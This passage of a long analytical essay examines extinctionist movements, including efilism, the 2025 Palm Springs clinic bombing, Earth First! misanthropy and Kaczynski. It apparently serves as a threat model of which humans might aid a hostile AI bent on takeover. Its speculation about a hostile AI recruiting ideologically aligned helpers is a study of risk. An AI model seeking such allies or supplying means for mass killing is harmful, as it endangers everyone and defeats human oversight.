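Suppose the people now alive and their descendants would have 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, while their replacements would have 300 and 90. An ordinary utilitarian subtracts suffering from happiness, gets 60 and 210, and favours killing and replacing everyone. A negative utilitarian compares only the suffering, 40 and 90, and would forbid the killing if those were the only two options. Knutsson finds the ordinary utilitarian's position more objectionable, since killing to prevent worse harm seems easier to justify than killing to create extra happiness. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, the philosopher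 Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, has conceded that many of the usual objections apply to both theories. He offers new counterexamples that he thinks apply only to negative utilitarianism, and the Center disputes them.

Knutsson shows that the world-exploder is a poor reason for choosing ordinary utilitarianism, but that does nothing to restrain someone who already holds the strict negative view. The theories also differ in practice, at least for judging a real believer. An ordinary utilitarian would consider killing everyone right only if better replacements were available or the future held more suffering than happiness, whereas a strict negative utilitarian would consider it right as long as they had a weapon that could do it.

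### Efilism and the red button

Gary Mosher, who makes YouTube videos under the name Inmendham, created efilism. Liszt cites an account that dates the movement's emergence on YouTube and Reddit to 2007. Mosher complained that earlier antinatalists had condemned only human procreation and ignored evolution and the fact that the worst suffering occurs in nature. Members of the movement's Reddit forum, which Reddit has since blocked, described DNA and the suffering of conscious beings as the greatest problem in the universe.

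The argument for including animals is that if suffering is bad, it is bad in any creature that can feel it. The vast majority of such creatures are wild animals. Knutsson, who is not arguing for efilism, summarises the evidence that their lives tend to go badly: many species have large numbers of offspring, most of which die young, and starvation, disease and injury are common. Benatar also thinks that coming into existence harms every sentient being. Efilists go further and believe humans must end the suffering of wild animals.

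Animals can't decide to stop breeding, so an efilist has to want humans to stop them before humanity dies out. Even that might not be enough, because simpler organisms could evolve sentience again. Liszt credits the philosopher Masahiro Morioka with showing that antinatalists who care about all sentient life therefore acquire an obligation to survive. To prevent other births, they would have to stay on as guards and have children to replace themselves.

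Other extinctionists find the ambition repugnant. Knight called it "more human hubris, thinking we know what's best for the natural world". Benatar also called it hubris, observing that humanity's record gives no reason to think people are very good at relieving suffering. Patricia MacCormack, a philosopher who also hopes humans will die out, doubts that people have any right to end other species. However, she would sterilise farm animals and accepts neutering rescued pets.

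Efilists often explain their position with a thought experiment in which a person must decide whether to press a big red button that would end all sentient life at once. The button is like Smart's weapon, except that it also kills animals and no ruler controls it. In the experiment, the button cannot fail, causes no suffering and leaves nobody to grieve. That leaves almost no objections except that the dead would lose the rest of their lives and were never asked. Anyone who would press the button thinks that ending suffering outweighs both objections.

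The idea dates back to at least 1892, when the French animal rights activist Marie Huot said in an interview that if she ever had the means to blow up the universe, and herself with it, she would be a criminal that day.

Shortly after the Palm Springs bombing, Torres asserted in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* that efilists would press the button without hesitation. That may be true of many of them, but, as with Torres's doomsday button, it is weak evidence of how they would behave. Torres also quotes a leading efilist who would accept even a slow and agonising death for every living thing if sentient life could not be ended any other way, and who used the phrase "by any means necessary". That remark deserves more weight than a willingness to press the button, because the speaker has accepted suffering that pressing the button would not involve.

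Mosher seems to care more about what people believe than what they do. He has said he would have no problem with an antinatalist who had a child the next day, so long as that person understood the principle and wanted to live by it.

### What promortalism adds

Promortalism holds that it is better for people who already exist to die sooner rather than later. It doesn't follow from efilism, because someone could want all sentient life to end through universal sterilisation while everyone now alive lives out their years. A promortalist might also think death is good for each individual but have no plan for the species. Torres treats efilism as antinatalism and promortalism combined, which matches the bomber's views better than it matches the definition of efilism.

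The Intercept's "What is 'Efilism,' the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?" (2025) quotes the manifesto attributed to the bomber. He called himself a promortalist, defined promortalism as making death happen sooner, preferably peacefully, and gave two reasons for it: to spare people their own future suffering and to stop them causing suffering to others. He named efilism as the ultimate goal. The second reason is more dangerous because it makes a person's death desirable for the sake of others, whatever that person wants.

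Nineteenth-century German pessimists had already held these views in different combinations. Liszt contrasts Eduard von Hartmann, who rejected suicide as selfish and hoped that all will in the universe would eventually end, with Philipp Mainländer, who rejected procreation, wished for extinction and believed in dying early.

Philosophers disagree about whether Benatar's views commit him to promortalism, which he rejects. Leak (2026) argues in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* that they do. Death deprives people of future goods but also spares them future harms, so whether it is a loss overall depends on the balance. Leak argues that if most lives are as poor as Benatar claims, the harms will usually outweigh the goods, and that the badness of annihilation is too slight or too unclear to reverse this result.

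Benatar answers that thinking well of one's life makes it better, and can make a life worth continuing when it would otherwise fall just short. Leak doubts that this could rescue many people if their lives are as bad as Benatar describes. But Leak assumes they are that bad without defending the claim, so someone who thinks Benatar exaggerates how badly life goes, as most people would, has no reason to accept the conclusion about death. That conclusion is also only about whether death is good for the person who dies, and does not make it permissible to kill anyone.

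### The step from birth to killing

In Eulogies for Everyone's *Two Ways of Wanting the Future to Be Empty* (2026), Liszt separates two claims that critics and sympathisers often treat as one. Antinatalism, in its most defensible forms, holds that the act of creating new people is wrong. Extinctionism holds that an empty world would be a better state of affairs. Neither implies the other. Someone may think procreation is wrong because nobody can consent to being born, and still be sorry that humanity will end. A person who thinks an empty world would be best may also see nothing wrong with a couple having a child.

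Neither claim permits killing. Justifying violence takes a third belief, that one may impose the better outcome on people who have not agreed to it. Most moral philosophers who aren't strict utilitarians reject this as a general principle. For example, a doctor may not kill one patient for organs to save five others, even if five survivors would be a better outcome than one.

Extinction can be involuntary even if nobody is killed. Liszt considers a substance that would sterilise everyone and argues that antinatalists who object to birth for lack of consent must also object to this, because it too imposes something grave on people who never agreed. The Palm Springs bomber complained in a recording that nobody had asked his consent before bringing him into the world, but he then injured four people who had not consented to being harmed.

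According to Torres, whom Liszt cites, most extinctionists think the only permissible route to extinction is for people to stop having children, and a very small number, mostly environmental extremists, have advocated omnicide. Torres, who has some sympathy with extinctionism, also accepts only the voluntary route.

Benatar rejected killing even in a case where Häyry expected him to think it right. Häyry asked him to imagine that the last human alive is dying and has a healthy guinea pig, also the last of her kind. The guinea pig will eventually be miserable without care, but the human could painlessly kill her first. Benatar objected that she still had a good stretch of normal life ahead and an interest in living it. He would approve of killing her only if she were already suffering unspeakably.

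Mosher released a video denouncing the bombing the day after it happened. In the remarks The Intercept quotes, he warns that lonely, despondent people with little investment in their own existence are dangerous, but he doesn't commit himself to a rule against killing.

Why someone rejects killing matters because some reasons would disappear if circumstances changed. A person who rejects it because everyone must choose for themselves, or because the victims have an interest in living, would reject it even with a perfect weapon. Objections based on the birth rate, the risk of leaving survivors in misery or human ignorance of ecosystems depend on what is feasible. Häyry, for example, rejects coercing humans on principle, but he argues for leaving wild animals alone partly because nobody yet knows enough about how to reduce their births or what the effects would be. Someone with only practical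 objections to omnicide might reconsider if an AI, or anyone else, offered a method that seemed reliable.

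## The Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing of 2025

At least one man has committed violence because he wanted all sentient life to end. On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, set off a car bomb outside American Reproductive Centers, a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He killed himself and injured four other people, all of whom had left hospital by the next day, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about the Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing* (2025). The clinic was closed for the weekend and none of its staff were hurt. Debris stretched more than 250 yards, and Akil Davis, head of the FBI's Los Angeles office, said it was probably the largest bombing scene Southern California had seen.

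The bomb destroyed no embryos, but accounts differ on whether any were in the building. ASIS's *Explosion Rocks California IVF Clinic in Apparent Extremist Attack* (2025) reports that the clinic stored its eggs and embryos elsewhere, while Davis thanked emergency crews for making sure that none at the facility were lost.

### Two men from the same forums

Less than three weeks later, federal prosecutors charged a second man, Daniel Park, 32, of Kent, Washington. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* alleges that Park sent Bartkus about 180 pounds of an explosive precursor in January 2025 and paid for another 90 pounds days before the bombing. Between the two shipments, according to the department, he spent two weeks at Bartkus's home, where the pair were "running experiments" in a garage. Records from an AI chat application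 show that Bartkus used it to research explosives three days before Park arrived. The department's account does not suggest that the program proposed the attack or had any aim of its own.

Park and Bartkus had met in online forums for antinatalists, according to an FBI briefing reported by Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025) in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*. Park had posted in one such forum on Reddit for nearly a decade and wrote in 2016 about recruiting others. Relatives told investigators that he had made promortalist remarks since high school, and that he and Bartkus had been visiting each other for at least a year. In March 2025 Park asked the forum whether any antinatalists near him wanted to hold protests or meet in person, but nobody replied publicly.

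Davis described the two as equals who had found each other online, and said no law enforcement agency had been tracking either of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb* (2025). The internet did bring together two people with a very rare belief, but Park's unanswered post shows how few people in those forums wanted even to attend a protest.

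Park flew to Europe four days after the bombing. Polish authorities detained him on 30 May and deported him, and the FBI arrested him when he arrived in New York. He faced up to 15 years in prison for providing material support to terrorists, and a grand jury later indicted him for malicious destruction of property. He died in a Los Angeles jail on 24 June. The county medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, according to Reuters' *Suspect in California fertility clinic bombing took own life at jail* (2025).

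No court tested the case against Park. Ding and colleagues note that investigators could not conclusively establish that the bomb contained the chemical he had supplied. It also remains unclear how much he knew about the target and the date. If the allegations are true, Park helped Bartkus roughly as an ally would help a hostile AI. He shared Bartkus's beliefs, supplied materials and gave his time.

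### What Bartkus wrote

Bartkus left a website and a 30-minute audio recording. His father told the Long Beach Post that the voice sounded like his son's, and the FBI's affidavit attributes the material to Bartkus. The site had a page of questions and answers, a map of related ideologies and a reading list.

The site drew on several doctrines. Its final aim, which Bartkus called "sterilizing this planet of the disease of life", came from efilism, and its case for earlier deaths came from promortalism. His complaint that he never consented to exist is a standard antinatalist one, though The Washington Times (2025) reports that his manifesto never uses the word "antinatalism". He was also a vegan who began with the treatment of farm animals and went on to argue that nature was worse.

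*Murder of the Universe?* (Pozzoli, 2025), the most detailed study of Bartkus's writings, finds that he used "efilism" and "promortalism" interchangeably but was clearly an efilist. Promortalism, as Pozzoli defines it, opposes harming others, which would rule out the bombing. Other writers define it more loosely, and Bartkus may simply have chosen the word he liked.

Bartkus took much of his presentation from other attackers. Pozzoli traces the question-and-answer format to the man who attacked mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, and regards Bartkus's failed attempt to livestream the explosion as another imitation. The reading list included transcripts of videos attributed to the man who attacked Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012. The speaker in the videos says he differs from the efilists in several respects but supports them because he hates life. Pozzoli argues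 that Bartkus was inventing a predecessor for himself because efilism had no history of terrorism to draw on.

Davis said that the Palm Springs bombing was the first violence the FBI had seen as a result of the antinatalist movement. The transcripts, if authentic, would show that an earlier killer sympathised with efilists, but not that he killed for their cause. He tried to destroy evidence before his attack instead of publicising a doctrine.

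### Grief and despair

Four weeks before the bombing, Lars Nelson killed his girlfriend, Sophie Tinney, 27, after she persuaded him to. Bartkus called Tinney his best friend, and she was prominent in online antinatalist communities. Prosecutors and the defence agreed that Nelson had never wanted to kill her and that she had pressed him for months, according to court papers described in Gig Harbor Now's *Suspect in Fox Island killing sentenced to 90 months following plea agreement* (2026). The defence said she was severely mentally ill and believed in antinatalism and negative utilitarianism. Nelson pleaded guilty to second-degree murder, and in June 2026 a judge sentenced him to seven and a half years.

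Bartkus wrote that he had never related to anyone so much as he did to Tinney. KIRO 7 (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that her death might have prompted the bombing. Her death on 20 April 2025 cannot have started the preparations, because Park had been buying the chemical since October 2022 and the experiments in the garage took place in January and February 2025. Grief may still have turned the preparations into an attack or determined its date, since there is no public evidence that the two men had chosen a target by February.

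There were other signs of distress. According to The Intercept, Bartkus wrote that he had borderline personality disorder, a condition that can involve impulsiveness and unstable relationships. Two days before the bombing, he posted on an online suicide forum that he would kill himself, with "some extra drama" that he said he probably shouldn't describe. Read's *The age of radical message-board utilitarian terrorism* quotes the post.

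Brian Levin, who founded the Center for the Study of Hate and Extremism in California, thought the despair came first. He saw Bartkus as a hopeless, unstable young man who used a distorted version of an obscure ideology to justify a violent suicide. Read gives the ideas more weight and places Bartkus among people in distress whose online reasoning leads them, step by step, to violence. Both accounts have some merit. Suicidal despair would explain why Bartkus was ready to die, but not why he chose a fertility clinic. Efilism would explain that choice, but thousands of others read the same forums and did not carry out such an attack.

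### Why one closed clinic

Bartkus meant the bombing as publicity to help efilism win the argument, and didn't expect it to end all life. In the recording he said that he wanted "to get people's attention", and he complained at length that social media companies were censoring efilist content. On his website he wrote that he hoped efilism would win the argument, which had to happen before the sterilising could begin.

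The bomber chose the clinic as a symbol. "IVF is like kinda the epitome of pro-life ideology," he said, using "pro-life" for anyone who approves of creating life, not just opponents of abortion. Kari, a freelance journalist, reported that Bill Essayli, the top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, also cited this ideology at a press conference as the reason for the target.

It isn't clear whether Bartkus deliberately chose a day when the clinic was closed. He said in the recording that he was "causing destruction and possibly death", so he accepted that he might kill someone. But a person trying to kill as many people as possible would probably not have picked an empty building. The Long Beach Post reported that an assault rifle was found near the wrecked car, so he may have planned to do more.

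The attack achieved little by the standards of the bomber's own doctrine. It caused pain, destroyed no embryos and led to efilists losing their main forum. It did bring them the national attention he had asked for.

His choice of a small target is therefore poor evidence that he would not have attacked a larger one. He wanted all life to end and was willing to risk killing strangers, but he had only a car and a garage to work with. He might have been interested in a hostile AI that offered him better means. Yet he also wanted an audience, and prepared the website, the recording and the camera to get one, which would have made him a risky partner in any plan that depended on secrecy.

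### Was he a negative utilitarian?

Bartkus may be the kind of attacker that Kallenborn and Ackerman had not found by 2023, one who explicitly adopted negative utilitarianism. His website named the theory. ASIS, relying on the Los Angeles Times, lists it among the philosophies he cited, along with promortalism and a veganism that opposes all use of animals. Rise to Peace (2025), a counter-extremism organisation, also found it on the site, in what it called a "word-salad of ideology". His main argument for promortalism, which rests on preventing suffering, also fits the theory.

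Other parts of Bartkus's writings don't fit strict negative utilitarianism. On that view, consent matters only if it affects how much suffering there is, but Bartkus treated the lack of consent as a wrong in itself. He said the attack came down to being angry that he existed. A strict negative utilitarian would also have had to expect the bombing to prevent more suffering than it caused, and the only way Bartkus hoped it might do so was by winning people over through publicity.

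So Bartkus qualifies if naming the theory in a manifesto is enough. His case is weaker evidence for Kallenborn and Ackerman's worry that the theory might lead a group to try to kill everyone, because he had one known collaborator and the two of them did not attempt that.

He may not have been the only case. Read describes Ziz, the leader of a militant vegan group allegedly connected with about half a dozen deaths, as a negative utilitarian. But Read applies the label broadly, even to Benatar, who does not argue from total suffering.

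The FBI said Bartkus had "nihilistic ideations". In *Killing for Nothing*, Baumgartner (2025) discusses the bombing as part of the trend the FBI calls nihilistic violent extremism, but points out that efilism is not nihilistic, because it asserts a moral duty to end suffering. Of the five classes of motive set out earlier, the philosophical one fits Bartkus best, since he wanted no sentient life to remain and gave moral reasons for it.

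### How antinatalists, efilists and platforms reacted

Antinatalists condemned the attack within hours. The moderator of several Reddit forums, including the main antinatalist one, called it "unjustifiable, incoherent, immoral, and disgusting", according to Gizmodo's *Reddit Bans Fringe Anti-Humanity Group After Attack on Palm Springs IVF Clinic*. The moderator also described antinatalism as explicitly nonviolent, said each individual should decide whether to have children, and hoped the clinic would rebuild.

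Mosher, the founder of efilism, was less consistent. In his video the next day he called the bombing stupid and pointless, insisted that it was "clearly not my fault" and complained that it had put "the entire subject in jeopardy". He later told the Long Beach Post that he did not encourage or incite violence. But the newspaper found an older video in which he said that making something extinct means having to "kill the generation" and that the "end game will require some unpleasant activity". In the same video he said he wasn't recommending killing everyone as a first option, "because I can't do it".

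That last remark may have been a joke. If he meant it, it is a practical objection that a reliable method would remove, and his complaint about damage to the cause is also practical. The Reddit moderator's appeal to individual choice, by contrast, would apply to any method. But Mosher has spent years making videos, and none of the reports connects him with planning an attack.

Reddit banned the efilism forum, which had more than 12,000 members. Reddit also removed copies of the manifesto and began automatically blocking new uploads. YouTube took down a channel thought to be Bartkus's. Gizmodo wrote that the forum advocated violence, but Pozzoli notes that it had rules against violent speech, perhaps partly to satisfy Reddit. Pozzoli adds that several prominent efilists had justified, played down or directly advocated violence.

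Efilists had a replacement forum on Reddit by the day after the ban, according to Baxter (2025) in *Was 'efilism' the extreme ideology behind the Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing?* It carried a notice that its philosophy did not encourage violence against others. Within hours, a post there directed readers to another new forum, which called for the extinction of all suffering life as quickly as possible.

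Simone Collins, a campaigner for higher birth rates, told Baxter that more antinatalist terrorism might follow. As of December 2026, no imitator is publicly known. Levin had been more worried that the publicity would lead unstable young people to harm themselves. The deaths connected with this case fit his concern better, because Tinney, Bartkus and Park all died between 20 April and 24 June 2025, and the bombing killed only the bomber.

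## Misanthropy at the edge of radical environmentalism

Ecological extinctionists want to save wild nature from people, whereas Bartkus wanted to end it because animals suffer in it. They took much of their vocabulary from deep ecology, whose founder did not share their hostility to humans. Their most notorious statements date from 1987 to the mid-1990s. Writers on terrorism still quote these statements as evidence that some environmentalists would exterminate humanity, although some of them were arguments, performances or jokes in their original context.

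### What Naess proposed

The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess coined the term "deep ecology". In *The shallow and the deep, long-range ecology movement*, Naess (1973) wrote that the movement accepted "biospherical egalitarianism—in principle", meaning that all living things have an equal right to live and flourish. He added "in principle" because any realistic way of life involves some killing and exploitation. He wanted environmental policy to go beyond pollution and dwindling resources, and he listed equality and classlessness among the deeper concerns, so he objected to the exploitation of people as well as of nature.

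Best and Nocella's *Igniting a Revolution* reprints a platform of eight principles that the American writers Bill Devall and George Sessions published in the 1980s. The first is that the flourishing of human and nonhuman life has value in itself. Another is that human life and cultures could flourish with a substantially smaller population. Someone can accept all eight and still want the population to shrink only through lower birth rates.

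Getting from this to wanting people dead takes further steps. Naess gave every creature a claim to live, but he did not say that anyone could add up the claims and sacrifice some creatures to improve the total. If they could, the death of a person whose way of life destroyed many other creatures would count as a gain. Acting on that reasoning also requires believing that one may impose it on people who have not agreed to it, the same belief that separates a violent antinatalist from a peaceful one. The most hostile writers went further and called humans a disease, which contradicts the first principle.

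### The AIDS article

Earth First! began in the American Southwest in 1980, when Dave Foreman and others gave up on lobbying and turned to blockades and sabotage. *Radical Environmentalism's Print History* (Taylor, 2018) reports that by 1982 Foreman had embraced deep ecology and promised to make the movement's journal a forum for it. Ecologists, pagans, anarchists, social justice activists and some misanthropes joined the movement and argued with one another in its journal.

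On 1 May 1987 the journal Earth First! (1987) published "Population and AIDS" by "Miss Ann Thropy", a pseudonym of the writer Christopher Manes. He assumed that only an enormous fall in the human population could save the planet's ecosystems. In his view, war or famine would eventually cause one but leave the world ravaged, whereas AIDS harmed only humans. He guessed that the population of the United States would have to drop to 50 million to undermine its industrial economy, and to five million before people could live by hunting, gathering and small farming. Fifty million was about a fifth of the US population at the time, and he concluded that AIDS would have to kill 80 per cent of the world's people to end industrialism.

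He doubted that it would, because governments would take harsh measures first. He also wrote that he did not mean to discount the victims' suffering. But he called AIDS "a necessary solution" and ended by adapting Voltaire's remark about God, writing that if the disease did not exist, radical environmentalists would have to invent it.

Manes meant the argument seriously, though he chose that last line to shock. He wanted about a billion people to survive, so he was not an extinctionist, and he proposed no action to spread the disease. The editors stated in the masthead that articles did not necessarily represent the views of the newspaper or the movement. Still, they chose to print the article, and Foreman had told an Australian magazine that the best thing to do about famine in Ethiopia was to let people there starve.

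Daniel Conner returned to the subject that December, in an issue that the Environment & Society Portal's *Earth First! 8, no. 2* summarises. No environmentalist, he wrote, would dream of joining the Hitlers and Pol Pots of the world as "active agents of population reduction", but few radical environmentalists would miss the irony if the Earth were to "rise and shake the flies off its back". Conner distinguished welcoming a catastrophe from causing one. An assessor should do the same, because someone who would be pleased to see a disaster may be unwilling to help cause it.

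The best-known attack came from Murray Bookchin, an American anarchist who traced environmental destruction to hierarchy and capitalism. In a 1987 speech to American Greens, he called such views "eco-brutalism" and compared them with the Nazis' doctrine of blood and soil. He argued that blaming humanity as a species put the same guilt on the exploited as on their exploiters. In the anarchist paper *Fifth Estate*, George Bradford made the related argument that the Earth had enough for all five billion people then alive, but capitalism misappropriated it.

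Writing as Miss Ann Thropy (1989), Manes replied in *Deep Ecology as Strategic Knowledge* that Bradford had asked only how many people the Earth could feed and had left out wilderness and other species. He argued that feeding five billion people took intensive farming, whoever owned the land, and that by that standard humanity had been overpopulated since "the first time it picked up a plow". He added that putting wilderness before human welfare was the only effective way to promote human welfare, by which he meant freedom from civilisation and its rulers.

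Manes had a point about land, since even a fairer society would need fields. But that is a reason to have fewer people, and it doesn't justify welcoming an epidemic. Bookchin was right that blaming "humanity" is too broad, since some people do far more damage than others. If he was also right about the cause, a smaller population under the same institutions might keep destroying forests.

Manes did not retract the AIDS article in his letter. Foreman, however, debated Bookchin in public in 1989, and in the book that came out of their exchange he admitted that his remark about Ethiopia had been insensitive. By the time the book appeared, he had left Earth First!, which he thought had taken on too many causes besides wilderness.

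### A request for a virus

Kallenborn and Ackerman quote a 1989 notice in the Earth First! journal as one example of extreme environmentalism. Its writer, "Gula", asked for contributions to research on a virus that would eliminate "Homo shiticus" and no other species. They don't mention that the notice was printed among jokes.

The notice is in "Mirth First!", a spoof insert in the September 1989 issue of Earth First! The insert has a mock date of 1 April 1990 and a price in "tree dollars". One item describes a secret scheme to release Siberian tigers in Yellowstone. Beside the notice is a quiz, "Are You an Eco-Brute?", whose title seems to be a dig at Bookchin. It tells the highest scorers they could get a job with Pol Pot.

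Gula may still have had such a wish, since people sometimes joke about what they want, but the setting makes the notice very weak evidence of a plan. There is no sign that anyone sent money or began research. Kallenborn and Ackerman's category doesn't depend on this example, though it appears to have fewer members without it.

Two years later the *San Francisco Examiner* ran an article headed "Tale of a Plot to Rid Earth of Humankind", in which a former CIA agent claimed that Earth First! had secret cells of scientists developing such a virus. Judi Bari, who organised protests against logging in northern California, pointed out in a reply that the agent had offered no proof. The reporter's best support was an anonymous 1984 letter to the journal. Bari wrote that her movement wanted people to change how they lived and did not want to eliminate them. *Why I Hate The Corporate Press* (Bari,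 1991) reproduces her reply.

Bari also thought such stories were dangerous, because they made people in timber towns fear Earth First!, and hatred of the group often turned violent. In May 1990 a bomb had exploded in her car, nearly killing her. The authorities accused her and her passenger, Darryl Cherney, of knowingly carrying it. In 2002 Cherney and Bari's estate won $4.4 million in a lawsuit against FBI and police officials.

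### The Gaia Liberation Front and the Church of Euthanasia

The Gaia Liberation Front openly wanted humans to become extinct. Its manifesto calls humankind an "alien species" and a "cancer". A spokesman known only as G supported the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement but thought its method too slow. G therefore also accepted involuntary sterilisation and said the Front would welcome a disease that killed only humans. G considered it self-indulgent to let everyone now alive live out their natural lifespan.

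This is as clear a statement of omnicidal ecology as exists, but the Front may have had almost no members. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Church of Euthanasia Timeline* calls it "amorphous". G is its only publicly known member, and there is no public evidence that anyone tried to carry out the manifesto. When an interviewer asked why G went on living, G answered as a propagandist would, saying that promoting the idea of extinction did more good than staying alive did harm.

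The manifesto's subtitle, "A Modest Proposal", comes from Jonathan Swift's satire recommending that the Irish poor sell their babies as food. Swift meant the opposite of what he wrote, but G defended the Front's position point by point and never hinted that it was satire. The subtitle is therefore better read as a taunt than as an admission that the whole thing was a hoax.

The Church of Euthanasia, which the electronic musician Chris Korda helped found in Boston in 1992, had a copy of the manifesto on its website. The church's one commandment was not to procreate. The World Religions and Spirituality Project classes it as antinatalist and traces its symbolic protests to Dada, an early twentieth-century art movement that used nonsense to mock respectable society. Korda staged the protests to offend, and they needed only a handful of people.

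The church was an art project, but it sincerely wanted fewer people. It insisted that the means be voluntary, unlike the Front, whose manifesto it hosted. But it also praised suicide, and its irony offered little protection to readers in despair. In 2003 the church removed material from its website after a woman in Missouri killed herself. Its work is not known to have led to an attack on anyone else.

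### Linkola's button

Pentti Linkola, a Finnish fisherman and writer who died in 2020, is the only one of these figures with a wide readership in his own country. In a 1994 newspaper article that Kallenborn and Ackerman cite, he said that, given a button to press, he would sacrifice himself without hesitating "if it meant millions of people would die".

Taken literally, the remark describes far fewer deaths than extinction would require. The world had about 5.6 billion people in 1994 and was adding more than 80 million a year. If the button had killed 10 million, population growth would have made up the loss in about six weeks. Linkola wanted a much smaller population under an authoritarian state that would ration births and consumption, and he wanted the survivors to live simply among other species.

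He was more serious than Gula and less playful than Korda, since he defended coercion in book after book. His writing set out a political programme, but he never had a party capable of carrying it out. There is no record of him attacking anyone. The foundation he started buys old forests to protect them from logging.

### The people who burned buildings

While these writers imagined mass death, other radical environmentalists were committing crimes. British activists frustrated by Earth First!'s strict nonviolence founded the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) in 1992. It had no leaders or membership list. Anyone could act in its name by damaging property for the cause and following its guidelines. The ELF told followers to inflict economic damage on those who profited from destroying nature, and to take all necessary precautions against harming people or animals.

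In the United States, arsonists using its name burned down a ski lodge under construction in Vail, Colorado, and were the presumed culprits when a Forest Service office in Oregon burned down in 1996. Much later the movement's journal, Earth First!, associated the ELF with more than 1,200 documented actions in the country. None is known to have killed anyone. If each action had the same independent chance $p$ of causing a death, a run of 1,200 without one would be unlikely unless $p$ were small:

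$$(1-p)^{1200} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.25\%$$

So the risk per action was probably below one in 400. That average favors the ELF, because a sympathetic journal compiled the count and included graffiti alongside more dangerous acts such as arson. The ELF's guidelines also made its record partly true by definition, because they excluded any arsonist who took no care to spare lives. However, the ELF is not known to have disowned a killing.

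Taylor (1998), in *Religion, Violence and Radical Environmentalism*, reviewed the wider movement's first 18 years, drawing on his own fieldwork among activists. He found little evidence that any of them meant to kill or maim, though some incidents did endanger people. An animal rights activist's arson at Michigan State University in 1992 forced two students to flee the building. Later that year in North Carolina, a mill owner shot at an apparent saboteur, who shot back and knocked him down without seriously injuring him. One activist, who had served about a month in jail for hitting a bison hunter with a ski pole, laughed at the word "terrorist" and suggested that if activists were terrorists, they would have killed people by now.

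Taylor gives several reasons for this restraint. Most activists kept in touch with their families. They met loggers and officials face to face, which made it harder to think of them as monsters. They distrusted charismatic leaders, and anyone proposing violence would hear other activists' objections. Many also believed that all life, including human life, was sacred, which is close to Naess's original principle. One Earth First! group applied this belief even to Barry Clausen, who had tried to link the movement to the Unabomber.

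The radical environmentalists who were hostile to humanity were generally not the ones willing to commit arson. According to Taylor, the journal gave more space after Foreman left to anti-racist and anti-capitalist causes, and also to arson. The ELF Press Office's *FAQ about the Earth Liberation Front* describes a group that worked "to protect all life on the planet" and targeted the capitalist state. Like Bookchin, its members blamed institutions rather than humanity.

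The movement's record has one serious exception. *Live Wild or Die*, a more extreme paper that some Earth First! activists started, printed the names and addresses of supposed enemies of nature as a hit list. Taylor recounts that Ted Kaczynski, an outsider to the movement, used such a list from the paper to choose one of the three people he murdered.

### Who uses these ideas now

By 2025–26, the misanthropic wing of deep ecology survived mainly in its texts. The voluntary human extinction movement still asks people not to have children. Eco-extremists, a violent current that began in Mexico around 2011, attack people in the name of wild nature.

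Eco-fascists, who combine environmentalism with racism and support for authoritarian rule, have found Linkola the most useful of these writers. Arktos, a far-right publisher, sells an English collection of his essays. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 called himself an eco-fascist. Later that year a gunman in El Paso, Texas, killed 23 people after writing that getting rid of enough people would make his country's way of life more sustainable. He targeted Hispanic people, and most of what he wrote was about immigration.

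Each man wanted his own people to keep the land and others to disappear from it, and used arguments about population to justify his choice of victims. Neither wanted humanity to end, so counting them as extinctionists would inflate the number of people who want everyone dead. Both were still far more dangerous than anyone who wrote for "Mirth First!".

Taylor predicted in 1998 that if terrorism came from radical environmentalism, it would most likely come from loners with no ties to the wider movement. He also expected the internet to help by exposing isolated activists to other opinions. The first prediction has held up better. The old journals are now online, and someone can read the AIDS article or Gula's notice without meeting a logger or an activist who would disagree with it.

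## Violence against technology and the people who build it

Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who bombed scientists, businessmen and airlines, was already the kind of loner Taylor expected. Others have since attacked people for developing nanotechnology, nuclear power and, in 2026, AI. Few of these attackers want humanity to end, but they matter here because they hate industrial civilisation, which a hostile AI might destroy.

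### Kaczynski's argument and his bombs

Between 1978 and 1995 Kaczynski mailed or planted 16 bombs that killed three people and injured 23. The dead were a computer shop owner, an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist. In June 1993 his parcels badly injured the geneticist Charles Epstein and, two days later, the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter. He later offered to stop killing if a major newspaper printed his 35,000-word essay, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, and the Washington Post printed it in September 1995. His brother recognised the style, and the FBI arrested Kaczynski in April 1996.

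Kaczynski began the essay by claiming that people have a psychological need to pursue goals that take real effort, and to reach some of them through their own decisions. He argued that industrial society feeds and houses people in return for little more than obedience, so they fill their time with substitute goals, which he thought included most scientific research. In his view, large organisations also make the decisions that govern people's lives.

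He then argued that nobody could reform this system. Its parts depend on one another, so a society can't keep modern medicine and give up the chemistry, computing and industry behind it. Each new technology also looks attractive by itself. At first a car gives its owner more freedom, but once most people have one, cities spread out until everyone needs one. Kaczynski concluded that people had to destroy the whole system, and soon, because its collapse would do more harm the larger it grew. He accepted that a sudden collapse would kill many people, since the world could no longer feed its population without advanced technology.

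The car example describes a real pattern, but the claim that no one can remove a single part is too strong. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without giving up refrigeration. Even a reader who accepted the whole argument would find no reason in it to kill a man who sold computers. Kaczynski also had a personal reason, writing in his journal in 1971 that his motive was revenge and that he didn't expect to accomplish anything by it.

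Kaczynski also wrote about AI long before most people worried about it. He asked readers to suppose that computer scientists built machines that could do everything better than people. If the machines made their own decisions, humanity would be at their mercy. He expected people to gradually become so dependent on the machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. He didn't expect people to hand over power deliberately or the machines to seize it. If a small elite kept control instead, it might exterminate everyone else as useless, or keep them as something like domestic animals. In *Anti-Tech Revolution*, written in prison, he went further and predicted that competition among technological systems would eventually leave the planet dead.

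To Kaczynski, then, a world run by machines was one of the disasters that justified the bombing.

### From nanotechnology to humanity

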